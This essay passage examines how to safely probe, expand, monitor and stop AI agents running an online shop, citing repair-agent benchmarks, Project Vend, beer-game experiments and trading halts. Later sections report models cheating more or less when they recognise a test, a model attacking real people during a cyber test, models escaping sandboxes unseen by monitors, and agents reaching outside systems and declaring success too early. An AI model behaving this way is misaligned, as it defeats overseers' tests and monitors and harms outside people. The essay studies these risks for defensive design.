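Snowden and Boone might object, because they warn leaders that demanding plans with defined outcomes can hide unexpected opportunities. A seller on eBay once tried offering a car, buyers responded, and cars soon became a popular category. Looking for particular signs can also make people miss others. The field guide cites an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules and 83 per cent missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. The guide recommends a "wrecking crew" of mavericks who look for unintended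 consequences before a decision, then watch for both expected and unexpected ones. At the shop, a colleague who isn't running the probe could watch the services that the probe is not supposed to affect.

Someone must also be able to undo the probe quickly, and even a small probe can be irreversible. In 1935, people released 102 cane toads in Australia to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. According to the guide, the toads didn't reduce the number of beetles and did massive harm to the country's wildlife.

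The last part of the design is a rule for when to expand or stop the probe. The engineer could decide to expand it from 1 to 10 per cent of customers if there is no sign of failure after ten minutes, and to end it at any sign of failure. The field guide gives no such numbers. It says people have enough evidence once they can identify "emerging coherence", which is too vague for an engineer in an outage. The Cynefin Centre's outline, *Field guide to managing complexity (and chaos) in times of crisis*, still lists a documented process for safe-to-fail probes as future work.

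The evidence for this advice is mostly anecdotal. Snowden and Boone's examples include eBay and YouTube, which are famous successes, and nobody has counted the companies that learned nothing from their probes or were badly harmed by them. The evidence from software is better because engineers can repeat the same failure with and without a particular safeguard.

### Releasing a change to a few customers

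Software teams already use much of this design. In a staged release, also called a canary release, they give a new version to a small share of users and extend it to the rest only if the measurements stay normal. If something goes wrong, they roll everyone back to the earlier version.

Suppose the shop handles 100 payments a minute and 30 per cent of them have failed since a new version of the payment service went live. The engineer suspects the new version and sends one payment a minute to the old one. If the old version failed just as often, ten payments in a row would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7^10), so ten successes are strong evidence that the old version works better. If the engineer is wrong, the probe has involved only ten customers.

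Rarer faults take longer to detect. If 1 per cent of payments fail, the engineer needs about 300 payments to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. At one a minute, that takes five hours. Sending 10 per cent of payments to the old version would cut the time to half an hour, but the probe would still need about 300 customers, and the engineer would have less time to notice a serious fault and stop.

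### Agents that undo a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that repairs cloud services. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, both with read-only access. A third attempts repairs, and a fourth undoes any that make things worse.

Before each attempt, the repair agent records the state of the system. The researchers define the severity of a state s as

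μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

where |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that express how much each kind of trouble matters. A complete outage has infinite severity.

The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. If severity is no higher at the end than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the change stays. Because the rule compares severity only at the start and end of an attempt, it allows temporary increases that customers might notice.

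Under this rule, any repair that raises severity is reversed, so severity after each attempt is never higher than when the failure was detected, however many repairs the agent tries. This holds only if the reversal is exact and the severity measure captures the harm. If a repair charged customers twice without setting off an alert, for example, it would stay in place.

STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect reversal is difficult when an action affects an application's own data or outside systems. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes handling a process that fails partway through by carrying out compensating steps in reverse order. For a failed order, the shop might cancel the delivery, return the item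 to stock and refund the payment. The customer may still have gone without the money for several days.

To find out how much undoing helped, Chen and colleagues ran three versions of STRATUS on 13 repair problems, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
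| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying without undoing solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Chen and colleagues conclude that a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix. The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13 problems. These numbers are small, and the results on a second set of 18 problems were less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of them, but in 8 of those 9 it restarted programs until the artificial fault disappeared, which may not work on a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

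STRATUS is closer to trial and error with the ability to undo than to probing in the sense used here, because each attempt is meant to repair the system and the attempts come one after another. But the comparison still shows how much undoing can help.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, tested it again in *SREGym* with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, running each of 90 problems three times. STRATUS repaired 78.5 per cent of the failures, slightly more than the 75.6 per cent that Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired with the same model. Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's ability to undo and retry. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself, STRATUS's success rate fell to 61.1 per cent, while Claude Code's stayed about the same, at 76.3 per cent.

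A disturbance during an attempt might raise the severity score and make STRATUS undo a good repair, though this is only a possible explanation. Clark and colleagues also saw every agent fixate on the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes one of the disturbances. Whatever the explanation, the usefulness of undoing depends on the measurement that triggers it.

The same tests suggest that acting can partly make up for not understanding. Without disturbances, STRATUS repaired 89 per cent of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 62 per cent of those it had diagnosed wrongly. It made 3.8 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. Sometimes the agent detected that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis, and sometimes it applied a standard remedy that happened to work.

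Overloads like the shop's were harder. In one problem, the services waited only 50 milliseconds for a reply and repeated a failed request up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processors set off a flood of repeated requests that continued after the strain ended. No agent identified both interacting causes in any problem of this kind. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, which included such overloads, STRATUS successfully repaired the system in 59 per cent of runs without disturbances and 31 per cent of runs with them.

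Agents can also stop watching too soon. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), the best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, completed 65 per cent of 20 realistic repair tasks. Common failures included making repairs that did not last and declaring success too early. The success criteria for a probe should therefore specify how long an improvement must last.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial failures. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, finds that the evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Rollback is a promising safeguard for the server agent, but nobody has yet shown how much it would help in a live shop.

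### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, ran an agent in a real but very small market by putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, most of whom were employees. Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler. The project kept both the agent's deployment and its actions small, so its mistakes could cost only modest sums.

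Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked why it gave staff a 25 per cent discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 1 April it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic still doesn't know what triggered this.

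Anthropic then changed many things at once. According to its *Project Vend* (2025), it moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gave Claudius a web browser, a customer-tracking system, a display of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's chief executive, and a third made custom clothing and other merchandise.

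Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required research one of the most effective changes and writes that it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". The AI chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

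Customers could still mislead the agents. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, based on an unsupported claim about a vote to choose a name for the chief executive agent.

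Project Vend limited harm well. In the second phase, Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. The project also exposed failures that would have been hard to list beforehand, and Anthropic notes that simulations "only get you so far". The project was weaker as an experiment. The model, tools, instructions and colleagues all changed, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the results. Employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have improved the results even if the agent had stayed the same. Anthropic recognised that the novelty was wearing off and invited Wall Street Journal reporters to test the system, and they found ways to get free goods.

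Anthropic doesn't mention a rule for when to expand its AI-run vending business. It opened shops in New York and London because employees there wanted them, when the business still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular products. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

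The most useful lessons from Project Vend became rules that applied before the agent acted, such as researching a price before quoting it. The project therefore supports using probes to find out which rules an agent needs, more than using them in place of rules.

### What 300 clean runs show

A company that wants a rule for expansion has to decide how many successes are enough. If the server agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for repeated trials of the memory crash.

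An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and fails in 1 per cent of them fails 100 times a day. The company would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the agent fails less than once a day. A single failure in the first 300 runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, or nearly 160 failures a day.

Whether 100 failures a day are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. The shop could probably survive 100 unnecessary restarts spread over a day, but it couldn't let 100 customers a day lose their order history. For actions that could do serious damage, limiting the harm from each failure protects the shop better than a record without failures does.

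The same arithmetic can set the size of each expansion. After n actions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, and at that rate the next m actions would produce 3m/n failures on average. If the company can tolerate three failures in the next stage, that stage can be as large as the whole record so far. Starting from 300 clean runs, the next six stages would be 300, 600, 1,200, 2,400, 4,800 and 9,600 actions, the last of which is close to a full day's work. Any failure would stop the expansion until someone had explained it. The calculation holds only if the runs are independent and the larger stages resemble the smaller ones. They may differ if, for example, an agent that adds a few database connections in a small trial adds thousands when it runs the whole shop.

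## Conditions under which probing fails

Expanding a probe in stages works only if the engineer sees the result of one stage before starting the next. Suppose the server agent takes 60 actions an hour, and the effects of each action show after six hours. By the time the first result comes in, the agent has taken another 360 actions. It would finish 300 runs in five hours, an hour before anyone could tell whether the first was clean.

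If the first action was a mistake, the agent may have repeated it 360 times. Stopping the agent then doesn't stop the damage, because the effects of those actions will keep arriving for another six hours. The engineer also learns little from them, because the feedback is no longer quick and clear, as Kahneman and Klein's condition requires.

### Effects that arrive late

Psychologists and management researchers have studied how people cope with such delays by putting them in charge of simulated systems. In Berndt Brehmer's simulation, the player is a fire chief who watches a forest fire spread on a map and sends out up to eight units, which take time to arrive. Brehmer and Nählinder summarize the earlier results in *Achieving what cannot be done*. Players quickly learned to allow for travel time by sending many units at once, but they had considerable trouble with dead time, the delay before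 a unit starts, and with late reports, possibly because they could watch a unit travel but had to infer the other delays.

Students learned little about timing even when the delay was visible. Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires that needed one, and 4.2 to distant fires that needed four. They still lost 5.7 squares to each distant fire, when correct orders from the starting positions would have lost only 4. They had also moved most of their units into the forest before any fire broke out. In a second experiment, with 40 students, players who couldn't move units in advance did not distinguish between nearby and distant fires. The students in the first experiment therefore seem to have avoided the timing problem more than they solved it.

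Dietrich Dörner had participants run a simulated town, Lohhausen, for 120 simulated months over eight sessions. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog post about the research, 48 people took part and many ruined the town's economy. Dörner's lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983) compared the best players with the worst. The worst worked on whatever problem was most conspicuous and dropped it when another drew their attention. The best were more consistent from session to session, backed up each main measure with several supporting ones, and examined their own strategy more often. Neither intelligence nor education explained the difference.

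In the Lohhausen simulation, a mayor who abandoned a measure before its effects appeared couldn't learn from it. But the simulation also had unclear goals and hidden connections between variables, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from delay.

The beer distribution game is a clearer example. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain and waits several weeks for it. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in storage and a dollar for every case they owe but can't deliver. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5. Only the retailer sees these sales, and the players may not talk to one another.

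*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) collected 48 beer-distribution games with 192 players and analysed the 11 whose records were accurate enough. On average, teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same limited information. Customers' weekly orders rose by 4 cases, but the factory's rose by 28, to an average peak of 32. Players ran out of beer, ordered far too much, and then couldn't get rid of the excess.

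Sterman found that a short formula explained most of the players' orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on the way)

α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and the target includes an allowance for goods ordered but not yet delivered. β is the share of those goods that the player takes into account, so a player with a β of 0 ignores every order until it arrives. The best value of β was 1, and the average was 0.34.

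The server agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the shop needs 12 more copies of a service, each copy takes six minutes to start, and the agent checks every two minutes. If the agent ignores copies that are still starting, it orders 12 at each of three checks before the first batch is ready, for a total of 36. If it counts 34 per cent of them, like the average player, it orders about 12, then 8, then 5, for a total of about 25, which is still twice what the shop needs.

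Most of Sterman's players blamed the customers for the swings in orders. When he asked them to draw customer demand, they typically drew a wave, and some refused to believe that demand had risen once and then stayed level. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that the swings persisted even when every player knew the probabilities of different levels of demand.

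Supervisors who know about a delay can allow for it. One of Sterman's factory players counted everything on order, and that factory's orders fluctuated less than those of the distributor it supplied. An agent could allow for delays more reliably than a person if the system gave it an accurate list of pending changes, though these experiments didn't test AI agents.

The engineer could also limit how many actions may be awaiting results. With a limit of ten and a delay of six hours, the agent could act once every 36 minutes on average, which is slow enough to learn from but too slow to be useful in an outage. Choosing the limit also requires knowing the delay, which people in a complex situation may learn only afterwards.

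### Harm that nobody can undo

Waiting for results doesn't help if the first bad result is a disaster. Most learning algorithms try all kinds of actions and keep what works, which is acceptable only if every mistake can be repaired. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, by asking someone instead of experimenting.

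In Plaut and colleagues' model, an agent faces one situation after another. Each time, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the agent never observes this probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 5,000. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent by its regret, which is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

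Asking the mentor would be of little use if each answer applied only to one exact situation, so Plaut and colleagues assume that answers carry over to similar situations. Under this assumption, when the agent reuses the mentor's answer from one situation in another, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from the probability with the right answer by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

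Their first theorem shows that if the mentor's answers can follow any pattern that fits this assumption, the agent must keep asking about a steady share of situations forever. If that share falls towards zero, in the worst case the agent's regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, arranged so that knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent choose in the next. An agent that seldom asks never learns about most of the groups, so it has to guess there, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

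The agent's regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor questions can both approach zero if the mentor decides by a rule from a family that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. The agent gradually learns which rule fits the mentor's answers. It uses that rule in familiar situations and asks when a situation is too far from those it has asked about. The paper measures simplicity by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, which both describe how many arbitrary patterns a family of rules can fit. The result for the VC dimension also requires that situations not be too concentrated in a few places.

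The share of questions may shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation and T is the number of steps, the upper limit on this share shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic terms. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many steps with one number and about four trillion times as many with ten. A real agent might need far fewer questions than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this within the lifetime of an online shop.

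The theorem is useful only with a mentor who is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. This requirement is hard to meet in a complex situation, because the engineer doesn't know what the action will cause either. The assumption about similar cases is also doubtful near a tipping point. A restart might be harmless when the database is at 79 per cent of capacity but start an overload at 81 per cent. A larger L can allow for such a jump, but the limit on regret then grows in proportion.

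A more modest rule, requiring approval only for irreversible actions, still works despite these problems. The engineer can refuse an irreversible action without knowing the best one, provided that refusing is safe. The agent may get less done under this rule, and the theorem doesn't measure that loss. Plaut and colleagues posed the open problem of whether an agent could also achieve good results when some actions are irreversible.

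### Full size and changed conditions

A probe sometimes succeeds only because it is small. In the beer game, factories' orders peaked at more than twice the level of retailers' orders because each link in the supply chain amplified the swings in demand. Someone who tested an ordering policy on a single retailer with a well-stocked supplier would not have seen this amplification.

Suppose the shop's database can handle 1,000 connections, 700 are in use on a busy evening, and each extra copy of the cart service opens 20 more. A probe with one extra copy brings the total to 720, and every payment succeeds. With 20 extra copies, the total would be 1,100 and payments would fail. Doubling the number of extra copies at each stage may not reveal the limit in time, because the total is 860 with eight extra copies and 1,020 with sixteen.

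Engineers can predict this from the number of connections, but not from the number of successful payments. They can therefore measure what a probe uses up as well as whether it succeeds, and test a copy of the shop under full load. Both precautions work only if someone thinks to measure the right quantity, which is hardest when nobody has seen the interaction before.

Past runs also lose value when conditions change. In Plaut and colleagues' model, old answers remain useful because the mentor's policy stays the same and the agent applies them only to similar situations. The engineer can learn little about the Christmas rush from a thousand clean restarts in spring. The company could apply the algorithm's caution by sending the agent back to a small stage whenever the model or the shop's software changes, or traffic leaves the range the trials covered. This would still miss a change in something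 nobody measures, such as customers' patience.

Conclusions about agents can go out of date within days. In November 2026, a blogger who writes as peralice reported that models often keep cheating when they are obviously being tested. Four days later, Anthropic released a model that cheated much less when told it was being tested.

### Agents that recognise a test

Probing an agent is informative only if the agent behaves as it would in ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published its latest findings on this in December 2026. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96 per cent of the runs of one test, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. AISI warns more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*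 (2026) that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

A model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as usual. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and tested only one change to the prompt, and peralice calls the results tentative.

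Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 also suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that an AI judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43 per cent of the audit's transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

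A clean probe could be nearly worthless if the agent recognises that it is being tested. An agent that fails in 30 per cent of the runs it takes to be real would have only a 3 per cent chance of passing ten test runs if it recognised none of them as tests, so ten clean runs would be strong evidence that an agent is safer than that. But if the same agent recognises 96 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, it fails in just 1.2 per cent of test runs, and its chance of passing all ten rises to 89 per cent. The engineer would then need about 295 clean runs to get equally strong evidence. This is a worst case, because AISI's figure counts runs in which the model thought about being in an evaluation, whether or not it behaved better as a result.

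When a model suspects that a probe is simulated, a failed probe loses less of its value as evidence than a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during a test at AISI. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

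Supervisors can partly avoid the problem of agents detecting artificial tests by probing with real work. An agent that serves 1% of real customers has nothing fake to detect. It may still suspect a test, though, and any mistake it makes affects a customer.

### When the test environment leaks

The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that a test environment may not hold.

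AISI's test of Mythos 5 went wrong differently, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm but still considers it a serious incident.

In other tests, the people in charge didn't know that the agent could reach the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed until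 August, when it was found in transcripts that the first search had missed.

All of these tests measured hacking ability, and AISI and Anthropic ran their models without the usual safeguards against misuse. A trial of the shop's server agent would be much less dangerous. But PocketOS lost its live database while its agent was doing a routine task in staging, so an agent in a test environment may still be able to damage live systems.

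AISI responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing after tightening its control of internet access, monitoring runs as they happen and reconsidering the design of its tests. These precautions are sensible for a company too, and controlling internet access doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

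Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. AISI also asked models to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. So an engineer watching a probe live could miss a simple failure, though they will probably notice an elaborate one.

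### Who pays for a failed probe

The people affected by AISI's test never agreed to take part, and nobody could have asked them, because the testers didn't expect to involve them. Testers can get consent only from the people they intend a probe to reach, so a leak in the test environment affects other people without giving them a choice.

The shop's customers are easier to identify, but they rarely know they are part of a probe. If the probe fails, they lose an order or an evening, while the company and its later customers benefit from what the engineer learns.

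Doing without probes can also harm customers. A company that releases a change to everyone at once exposes every customer to its faults, and one that changes nothing during an outage leaves them with a broken checkout. If 30 per cent of payments are failing and an engineer sends a few customers back to the old version, those customers will probably be better off than the rest. Such a probe needs much less justification than one that gives a few customers worse service for the sake of others.

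The company could try a change on its own staff first, ask for volunteers, or choose customers at random so that the burden doesn't always fall on the same group. But staff may not feel free to refuse, volunteers may be more patient than other customers, and random selection, though fair, doesn't obtain customers' consent. The company can also promise to compensate anyone who loses money, which is a good remedy for a lost sale.

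Compensation doesn't work for every kind of harm. A probe large enough to reveal a fault that affects one customer in a hundred will harm about three customers. An apology and a voucher may be enough if their parcels arrive late, but if an online pharmacy probed an agent that writes dosage instructions, those three people could be seriously hurt. The pharmacy would have to find faults some other way, for example by running the agent on old prescriptions and having a pharmacist check every answer.

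## Acting first when there is no time to learn

A probe is useful only if the engineer can wait for its result. When failures spread too fast to wait, Snowden and Boone recommend act-sense-respond, but they don't specify which action should come first.

Acting first can also do more harm than waiting. Suppose 30 per cent of the shop's payments are failing. Closing checkout turns away the other 70 per cent too, so the shop loses more than three times as many sales. If the failed payments do no further harm, the engineer should leave checkout open. If the failed payments charge customers for orders the shop never records, closing it is probably right. To make this choice, the engineer needs to know what harm each failure does, but not why payments fail.

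### Five emergency actions

The most obvious first move is to stop the agent. This helps if the agent is causing the trouble, for example by restarting services that then flood the database. It does harm if the agent's work is keeping the shop running or the agent is halfway through a change. Suppose the agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each one from the old database after copying it. If the engineer stops it after 40,000 records, neither database is complete, and some customers can't log in. If the agent instead waited to delete the old records until it had copied and checked all of them, the engineer could safely stop it at any point during the copying. Stopping the agent also doesn't stop jobs it has already started on other machines.

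The engineer can cut the agent's access by withdrawing its credentials, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop or another program restarts it. However, any service that uses the same credentials fails too, and the agent can no longer undo a half-finished change. Often the engineer can instead withdraw only the agent's permission to make changes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9 per cent of the tool calls by an agent that investigates faults at Amazon only read data. An agent like that could keep investigating after losing permission to change anything.

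The engineer can also isolate part of the shop, such as the search page, so that its faults can't spread to the rest. This works if the other services can run without search. If they keep retrying their requests to it, isolating it can cause a new overload.

Returning to a known state is a good choice if that state worked and nothing around it has changed since. But restoring last night's database erases today's orders, and an old version of one service may misread messages from newer services.

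Finally, the agent can hand control to a person. This brings in human judgement, but it takes time, and the person may know less than the agent about the current state of the shop.

Software can carry out some of these actions automatically. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents caused by agents, contains and repairs the damage, and then writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Checking for an incident took a small fraction of the time the agent spent on its task, but containment and recovery typically took about as long as the task.

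### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. The program, which was not an AI agent, acted faster than its supervisors could understand what it was doing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

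The program ran on eight servers. In late July, Knight installed a new version on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked. All the servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version reused the marker that had once switched it on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

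When the market opened on 1 August, marked orders that reached the eighth server activated the old function, which kept trading after the orders had been filled. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the program was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new version from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so they activated the old function on those servers too.

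In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight tried to fix the problem by restoring an earlier version of the program, which is usually a cautious choice but could work only if the new version was at fault. Disconnecting the program would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, though it would also have interrupted a system that handled roughly 1 per cent of US share trading. Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought, but its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the program ran.

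Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

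### Trading halts

Stock exchanges set up emergency stops in advance. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. The market-wide halt required a fall of at least 10 per cent, so it never took effect. But one exchange's software automatically paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, which was too short a time for anyone to diagnose the crash. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise, although the pause may not have been the only reason.

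US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly, and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent, for another 15 if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of them.

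Pausing trading in individual shares has sometimes made matters worse. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold a collection of shares. Traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares weren't trading. An engineer who isolates one service can likewise cut off information that other services need.

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule to halt trading across its whole stock market. A fall of 5 per cent paused trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule the next day. Because the two limits were close together, investors had a reason to sell quickly after the first pause, before the second limit stopped them. The Chinese regulator called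 this a magnet effect. Share prices were already falling for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the rule added to the fall.

### Does the action have to be prepared?

These cases don't support taking just any action. Knight's staff improvised a repair and made the problem worse. China's halt was planned in advance, but its designers misjudged how investors would respond.

Improvisation sometimes works. Dodge's escape fire at Mann Gulch saved his life, though not his crew's. *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a post on the software engineer Lorin Hochstein's blog, argues that people have to improvise when a failure is completely new. But Woods (2019) writes that responding to surprise requires "preparatory investments" that make later adaptation possible. An engineer can disconnect an agent in an unforeseen emergency only if somebody has already built a way to do so.

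Emergency action therefore still requires planning but, as with the delay on deletions, the company only has to understand the system, not predict which fault will occur. It has to know how to stop the agent, what state the shop will be in afterwards, and who may give the order. It can work this out before an emergency by stopping the agent in a copy of the shop.

Act-sense-respond is reasonable advice if the first action keeps the damage from spreading, but it is dangerous if people take it as permission to try repairs before they have any idea of the cause.

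### Agents as first responders

An agent that is already watching the shop can act sooner than an engineer who is asleep. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies should make agents the first to respond to every alert, and is building a company on this idea. People have limited attention, so companies set their alert thresholds high and miss early signs of trouble. Agents could run thousands of checks, dismiss false alarms, fix what they can and call an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled.

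His practical proposals are more cautious than his title suggests. When an agent finds a fault in the code, it should usually write a correction for an engineer to accept or reject. He advises teams to start with one noisy alert and a read-only agent, and to compare the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents well but worries about an incident they can't handle. In his scenario, the agents attempt a repair without calling anyone, make the outage worse and try again. When people do join, they have to understand the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and the behaviour of the agents, which may still be making changes. He imagines people fighting the agents for control of the system.

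They disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that a problem is beyond it before doing damage. Tests of STRATUS, the repair system with an undo agent, partly support both views. STRATUS often kept acting on a system it had misdiagnosed, but it still repaired most of those failures, and it could undo attempts that made things worse. An agent without that ability would be closer to Hochstein's scenario. Knight's staff also made an outage worse before they understood it, so replacing agents with people wouldn't remove the danger.

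*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies Bainbridge's ironies of automation to incident response, because engineers learn how a system fails by handling routine incidents.

### Results from live systems

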